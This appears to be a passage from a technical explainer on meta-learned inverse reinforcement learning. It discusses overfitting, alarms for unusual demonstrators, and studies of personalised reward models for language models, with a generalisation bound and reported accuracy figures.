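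A neural network has no list of rewards to which a designer could add 1 per cent. The designer could approximate this remedy by adapting two copies of the network, one from the learned initial weights and one from random weights, and comparing how well they predict demonstrations that neither has used. This doubles the computation and reserves some of the scarce demonstrations for testing. No version of the remedy helps distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour.

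### Wider training, longer adaptation, and alarms

More varied training tasks address the cause of overfitting. If some training demonstrators preferred grass, the outer loop would have to make the terrain costs easy to change. But such people take work to find, and a wider prior gives less help with ordinary people. If the number of equally plausible rewards doubles, the learner must infer one more bit from every new person.

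Extra gradient steps, which helped MandRIL on new tasks, let the learner move further from its starting point. But they also weaken the prior on every task, which again raises the risk of overfitting to the demonstrations.

A learner could instead try to detect unfamiliar demonstrators, by comparing the probability of the new demonstrations under its prior with the probabilities typical of training tasks, and then ask for help or more data. Suppose the learner with the narrow prior flags anyone who uses the paving on two or fewer walks out of ten. This catches 68 per cent of people who prefer the lawn and wrongly flags 2.7 per cent of the others. If one pedestrian in a hundred prefers the lawn, only about one flag in five will be correct. With five walks, it would be harder still to tell whether someone has unusual preferences or just happened to walk differently that week.

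### Reward models for one person

Work on adapting rewards to new people is now most active in language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat building reward models from human data as a form of IRL. The state is the text so far, and an action adds a word or word fragment. Adding text always has the same result, so the dynamics are known and only the reward has to be inferred. The evidence is usually people's choices between two answers, and each person is a task.

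A single reward for everyone has an obvious cost. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, always giving the more popular answer leaves 49 per cent dissatisfied every time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, who raise this example, also derive a bound on how far a reward model's average loss on its training data can be from its loss on the whole population. For a fixed model, n people and m comparisons from each, it is

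[g + √(g² + 18gn(W/m + X))] / 3n

where g = log(2/δ). W measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and X how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person shrink the part due to W but leave X untouched.

With W = 0.05, X = 0.01 and a 5 per cent risk, the bound is 0.078 for 50 people who make ten comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 50 people lower it only to 0.070. One comparison from each of 500 people, the same total as in the first case, lowers it to 0.032. Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when they come from as many people as possible. But a learner that has to practise adapting still needs several comparisons from each person, because a single one leaves nothing on which to test the adapted reward.

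Their model learns a set of reward features from many people. For a new person, it freezes the features and fits only the weights, which takes only a few comparisons. This can work for some people unlike anyone in training. If everyone in training liked short answers, but to different degrees, the model could learn a feature for length and give it a negative weight for someone who likes long ones. If everyone liked short answers equally, training would not require the model to separate length from other qualities. SpriteWorld's terrain costs are an example of this second case.

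*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) shows the benefit of sharing structure across users' reward functions. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, its method predicted the user's other choices 10 to 15 per cent better than a single reward function for everyone, on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. Training a separate model for each user worked poorly, as one would expect if the models overfit to so few answers.

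Cai and colleagues, whose method learns a starting point for each user's weights, found smaller gains. They used conversations rated by 1,287 people and summaries rated by 40, and trained on half the people in each group. For the people left out of training, a single shared reward was 64.2 per cent accurate on conversations and 67.8 per cent on summaries. Their method, using the same language features, reached 64.9 and 69.0 per cent. It was about as accurate for these people as for those it was trained on, which suggests that it had not overfitted to the training group.

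However, Cai and colleagues split people at random, 20 times. The people held out of training therefore came from the same population as the people in it, which is the case the theory covers. A harder test would hold out a whole kind of person, for example by training on people who like short summaries and adapting to people who like long ones.

The nearest thing to such a test is their breakdown by user. On conversations, the tenth of users for whom the method did worst had an average accuracy of 37.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Picking out the worst tenth after seeing the results exaggerates the problem, however. If every user had a true accuracy of 65 per cent and ten test choices, chance alone would bring the worst tenth's average down to about 37 per cent. The summaries are a better guide because each person labelled thousands of pairs. Competing methods also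 dropped sharply for the hardest users on summaries, though that group was only four of the 40 people.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a model picks the answer that suits a particular user, provides further evidence that general reward models miss individual tastes. On questions about society and culture, one family of models without access to user profiles scored 56 per cent at 1.8 billion parameters, 75 per cent at 7 billion and 67 per cent at 20 billion, so size alone did not solve the problem. A judge given each user's criteria was almost always right. The paper attributes much of the models' success to the overlap between personal criteria and things nearly everyone likes.

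Cai and colleagues give unusual users more weight in the outer loop by multiplying each user's loss by a number between 0 and 1. This number rises with the loss and equals one half at a chosen threshold. With the threshold at the median, accuracy rose from 37.2 to 37.9 per cent for the worst tenth of new users and from 64.5 to 64.9 per cent overall. When the threshold was set so that only the hardest tenth of each batch lay above it, overall accuracy fell and the hardest users did no better. Some of those users may have been inconsistent, and giving inconsistent answers more weight fits the model to noise. Reweighting also can't make up for people missing from the training data, who would still need to be recruited.
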